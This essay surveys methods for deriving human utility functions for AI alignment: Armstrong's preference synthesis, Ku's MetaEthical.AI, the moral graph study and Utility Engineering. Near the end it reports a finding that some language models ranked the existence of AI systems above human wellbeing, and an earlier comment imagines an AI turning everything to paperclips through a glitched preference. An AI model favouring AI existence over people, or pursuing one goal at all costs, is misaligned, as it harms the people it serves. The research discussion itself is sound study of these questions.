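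Classifying a wish as a preference or a meta-preference affects the result. Suppose enjoyment favours *The Rise of Skywalker* over *A New Hope* by 4, craftsmanship favours *A New Hope* by 3, and the wish to be able to defend the ranking has a weight of 2. If this wish is an ordinary preference for ranking *A New Hope* higher, that film wins by 5 to 4. If it is a meta-preference against relying on enjoyment, enjoyment falls to 2 and *A New Hope* wins by 3 to 2. The winner is the same, but the meta-preference also halves the weight of enjoyment in every other comparison, including those where Armstrong could easily defend his taste.

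A commenter doubted that people have anything like systematic meta-preferences. He thought a preference exists only at the moment of a particular decision, and that many decisions together show at most some statistical regularity.

Armstrong took the exercise as evidence that people construct their preference orderings and that the construction has no single clear outcome. The evidence is weak because he ranked the films only once and was himself the subject, the investigator and the inventor of the method. He believed that he would have produced a substantially different order in another mood, but he did not repeat the ranking to check. He called his efforts "pretty sloppy" because he had mostly used the first or second criterion that came to mind, and he expected an AI using one-step hypotheticals to obtain a more stable ranking. The exercise did not test normalisation, because he assigned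 no weights and chose no unit.

### Conflicting views about population

An exercise by Armstrong that predates the agenda includes weights, but its subject, H, is imaginary. H has never thought hard about population ethics, the study of how to compare worlds that contain different people. H vaguely favours total utilitarianism and also cares about equality. H has many examples of good and bad societies in mind, from history, novels and films. Armstrong allows the fictional examples because they can express what a person values, even though they are not evidence of how the world works. H's only meta-preference is for simple models.

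The AI in the exercise predicts how H would respond to three well-known ideas. The mere addition argument holds that adding people with lives worth living doesn't make a world worse if nobody else loses. Combined with steps that equalize wellbeing, it leads to the repugnant conclusion, that a vast population with lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller and very happy one. In the very repugnant conclusion, the world ranked as better also contains people in torment. H accepts the logic of mere addition but recoils from both conclusions.

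Armstrong's synthesis gives total utilitarianism some extra weight because H likes simple models and finds the argument for it persuasive. But the argument does not work from an egalitarian starting point, since the added people may be worse off than the rest. Total utilitarianism therefore gets only part of the weight of simplicity, in proportion to its strength relative to equality.

With illustrative weights of 6 for total utilitarianism, 4 for equality, 8 for the examples and 5 for simplicity, total utilitarianism receives 60% of simplicity's 5, which raises its weight to 9. The final function is a weighted sum of total wellbeing (9), equality (4) and a theory fitted to H's examples (8). Armstrong expects this theory to be mostly a form of prioritarianism, which holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Because the three weights are comparable, the function favours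 worlds that do fairly well on all three components. A large gain in total wellbeing can outweigh slightly more inequality, but the function excludes worlds that maximise one component and minimise the others.

Armstrong pointed out that if the AI had first combined H's views and then tested the argument on the combination, the argument would have failed and total utilitarianism would have stayed at 6. Its share of the total weight would then be 33% instead of 43%. The AI also has to decide which arguments to present and whether to measure H's preferences before or after H hears them. Armstrong picked these three because they are familiar to him and to many philosophers.

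Correcting H's factual errors can also change H's preferences. Armstrong imagines a religious fundamentalist whose idea of heaven would in fact make everyone there miserable. Convincing this person of that could break many of their other preferences too.

Armstrong is very reluctant to discard a preference completely. He reasons that a weak one makes little practical difference, whereas most imagined AI catastrophes involve goals that are too simple. A commenter replied with an example in which an AI has a thousand weak preferences, each meant to have a maximum of 1, but a glitch gives one of them a maximum of a million, which the AI can reach by making paperclips. The other 999 preferences can contribute at most 999 in total, so the AI makes paperclips. The commenter also thought an AI might satisfy a slight preference for not wiping out beetles by keeping a few in a box and using everything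 else for another purpose.

Armstrong agreed, and thought a smoothed minimum would work better than a sum. He maintained that keeping every preference was necessary but not sufficient. Equal-range normalisation would reduce the faulty preference to a range of 1, but only if someone found the glitch before setting its unit.

Another commenter found a problem with the equal-range rule that Armstrong used. In this exercise, the range of a preference runs from the worst to the best that the person could bring about. If someone with one eight-billionth of the world's resources could take over everything, the range of their preference for total happiness would grow about eight billion times, while the range of a preference with strongly diminishing returns might grow only 2 or 100 times. Dividing by the range would then make each happy life count for much less in the powerful person's function.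 The same AI would assign different values to two people who differed only in their power, which the commenter thought made no sense. Armstrong replied that the range is supposed to measure how much a preference gains when the person turns from opposing it to serving it, and that this gain is huge for somebody about to program a powerful AI. He explained what the unit means, but not why Ruth's promotion should change how much she cares about equality.

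### From synthesis to concept extrapolation

Armstrong later left the Future of Humanity Institute, and by his 2022 interview with AXRP he was working at Aligned AI. He regarded concept extrapolation as the centre of the alignment problem.

He told AXRP that he did not know which way of extending human values would be best. One could extrapolate a person's low-level values and then fit them to her meta-preferences, or start with the meta-preferences and extend the low-level values to fit them. One could also rely heavily on human feedback, or idealise that feedback in the way people themselves would want. He thought some of these methods might fail immediately. The 2019 agenda had specified how meta-preferences act on lower-level preferences, but by 2022 this was one option among several.

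His first mathematical account of model splintering used category theory, a general theory of structures and the translations between them. It was too general for him to tell whether concept extrapolation would succeed in the real world, since he could easily construct toy worlds in which it succeeds and others in which it fails. He argued that human values contain a finite amount of information, even counting every person's judgement of every short situation they could realistically encounter. How hard it is to extend those judgements safely to very different worlds seemed to him "far more an experimental question than it is a theoretical one".

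This explains the direction of Armstrong's later work. The image tests, the 2023 CoinRun experiment, the 2025 method for fully correlated features and the 2026 posts on value generalisation all concern what a goal means in a new situation, which is part of symbol grounding. None of them combines one person's conflicting preferences. Armstrong had good reason to begin with symbol grounding, since a mistake about what "rich" means affects every later stage, but work on those stages has not advanced much beyond the 2019 examples.

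### MetaEthical.AI

June Ku's MetaEthical.AI covers more of the process of deriving a utility function from a brain than any of Armstrong's experiments, but only in principle. Ku wrote it as a program in setlX, a little-known language based on set theory. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, Ku's introduction to the project, assumes unlimited computing power and a complete low-level causal model of the world and the adult brains in it.

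The program takes these models as input. For each brain, it looks for a decision algorithm, which describes the brain in terms of beliefs and preferences instead of physical states. The algorithm has to match the brain's causal structure, compress the brain's behaviour well and be charitable, which means portraying the person as coherent and good at pursuing her goals.

Charity is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, while the brain's causal structure is evidence that goes beyond behaviour.

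Ku grounds symbols in a person's own sensations. The simplest mental contents refer to these sensations, and more complex ones are logical and causal combinations of them, such as "the cause of this sensation". A commenter objected that if one of two identical thermostats were connected to a heater and the other to an air conditioner, an observer couldn't tell what either was for without looking at what it was connected to. Ku replied that a system refers to outside things only if that best explains its own reasoning, so a thermostat refers at most to its internal states. The commenter then asked for whom the explanation has to be best, since someone with perfect knowledge of physics could predict what a brain would do without mentioning beliefs or desires.

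In this design, higher-order preferences are about what to value and how to decide. Ku first tried to extract a person's criteria for such decisions and apply them directly, but concluded that brains are too messy for this. The revised program simulates many ways the person could continue and combines the values she ends up with. A continuation gets more weight if it better satisfies her higher-order criteria, and less if her values have changed for reasons unrelated to those criteria.

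Suppose Ruth's love of new clothes weakens in one continuation because she has reflected on her wish to be generous, and in another because of a head injury. Only the first change would count. A commenter doubted that one can always separate the two, because what is a bias for one person may be a taste for another. Ku defined a distortion as any change in values that does not come from satisfying the person's higher-order criteria. This definition is usable only if those criteria are clear enough to identify, and the *Star Wars* exercise put that in doubt.

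Writing the theory as code exposed at least one error. Ku's method of combining several people's values ranked outcomes without recording how much better one was than another. A reader asked how the method would choose between the middle outcome and an even chance of the best or the worst. Ku accepted that the preferences would have to cover gambles as well.

Ku believes that everything in the program is computable except Kolmogorov complexity, which could be replaced with an approximation. The running time would be "super-duper exponentially exponential". When Ku discussed the program with readers, about 42% of its procedures had an automated test, and these were generally the easier ones. Ku expected the remaining bugs to be fairly minor, but nobody can check that by running the program on a brain. The program is best regarded as a very precise statement of a theory, and there is no evidence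 yet about what it would return for Ruth.

### The moral graph

For *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) recruited 500 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot: a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework, or a user asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January carried.

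GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about how a chatbot should respond. If someone began with a slogan such as "abortion is murder", GPT-4 asked what good thing the rule protected, or asked about a time when the participant had lived by that value. It tried to identify what the person attends to when making such a choice, and it excluded purely practical considerations. For example, in choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend, "is it open?" would not count, but "can we talk intimately there?" would. GPT-4 summarised the answers on a "values card", which the participant could edit. 97% of participants arrived at a card.

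The next step resembles collecting meta-preferences. GPT-4 wrote stories about fictional people who moved from one value to another. Each participant read three of them and judged whether the person in each had become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues call one value wiser than another in a given context if a person who learns to choose by the first no longer needs the second, because the first clarifies what mattered about the second or balances it against something else.

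Where a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the less wise value to the wiser one. The resulting moral graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle. The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm developed to rank web pages. If one participant judges A wiser than B and another judges D wiser than A, the first judgement also raises D's score. Participants took a median of 15 minutes.

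Ranking values by PageRank could let uncommon knowledge rise to the top. One value, "Informed Autonomy", came from a woman who had considered having an abortion. As more people took part, it rose to the top of the PageRank order but slipped slightly in a simple vote count. This single case can't show that values informed by relevant experience generally rise.

In a follow-up survey, 89.1% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value was not voted the wisest. These are good results for a process that began with the topic of abortion, but they do not show that the chosen values are wise. The stories were designed to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, so a reader's agreement may reflect a persuasive story as much as a prior view about the two values. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the method is susceptible to bias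 from the model. Showing other participants a story in which somebody moves in the opposite direction would help measure this bias.

They also checked whether the values apply beyond the question that produced them. Participants endorsed 38.2% of the cards they saw from their own scenario and 38.3% of those from the other two. But the software had chosen cards similar to each participant's own value, from lists of popular and recent ones, so people mostly saw cards that were likely to suit them. The test provides little evidence about values in general, and less about situations as strange as one involving a conscious plant.

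The graph handles conflicting values differently from Armstrong's construction. Klingefjord and colleagues reject averaging because it loses the context in which each value applies and cancels out what people learn as their values change. In about 4% of cases they found no resolution and left two values unranked, whereas Armstrong's procedure would combine both in a weighted sum.

The graph also represents a group, so Ruth's wish to care less about clothes would appear in it only if most participants agreed that people in general become wiser by making that change. The graph has no weights for the strength of her own preferences and no common scale for adding them. Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model on the graph to future work.

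### Utilities fitted to language models

The largest test of the fitting stage used language models as subjects. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) showed 23 models pairs of outcomes and asked which implied state of the world each model would prefer. The pairs came from 500 short descriptions, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". The models could answer only "A" or "B".

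They asked about each pair in both orders and repeated the questions to estimate how often a model chose each outcome. Then they fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of every outcome as a random quantity with a mean μ and a variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) )

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If the means are 2 and 1 and both variances are 0.5, x wins 84% of the time. If both variances are 2, it wins only 69% of the time. Like Armstrong's least squares, the method finds the scale that best accounts for many comparisons, some of which may conflict. Unlike his single weight, it has a separate number for uncertainty.

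As models became more capable, their choices became more decisive and less cyclic. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly sampled triples of options formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected if coin tosses had decided every comparison. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that these models have coherent value systems. They also report troubling examples, including models that ranked the existence of AI systems above human wellbeing in their choices.

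The choices were far from random, which is important evidence that a single scale can summarise a large and varied set of comparisons. The evidence for completeness is weaker, because the prompt did not let a model answer that it could not rank two outcomes. A gap in its preferences would therefore appear as a choice or as inconsistency between choices. Mazeika and colleagues note that decisiveness alone could come from a random arrangement of preferences, so they also measured cycles. The models they tested date from early 2025 or before.

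The method would need changes before anyone used it on Ruth. 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, and at ten seconds a pair, she would need almost 350 hours to judge each one once. Mazeika and colleagues had their software select the most informative pairs instead of asking about all of them, which would help with Ruth too. But repeated questions could change her preferences.

The fitted scale also reflects how consistently someone chooses, which can differ from how much they care. Ruth would always take £10 over £9, although the extra pound hardly matters to her. She might choose nursing over restoring furniture only six times out of ten, even though her career matters a great deal to her. If these were the only two comparisons and every outcome had the same variance, the fit would put a larger gap between the sums of money than between the careers. Comparisons between money and careers could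 correct this, if she could make them.

Mazeika and colleagues also tried to change a model's utilities to match those of a citizen assembly, and report that this reduced political bias and carried over to new scenarios. Armstrong's agenda would need a similar step to get a finished utility function into an AI. However, their target came from a group rather than one person, and the fitting didn't use preferences about which preferences should count.

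None of these systems asks one person how much each of her own preferences should count, changes the weights accordingly and checks the result with her. A small experiment could do this without measuring anyone's brain activity. Researchers could collect Ruth's comparisons of routes, evenings out and holidays, fit one function to them, and ask which of her reasons she would like to count for less. They could then adjust the function using Armstrong's rule and offer her new choices made by both versions, without telling her which was which. Her answers would be evidence only about familiar situations, but they would show whether a person can put a number on a wish like "I want this fear to count for less". Armstrong's rule requires such a number, and none of these studies measured whether people can give one.
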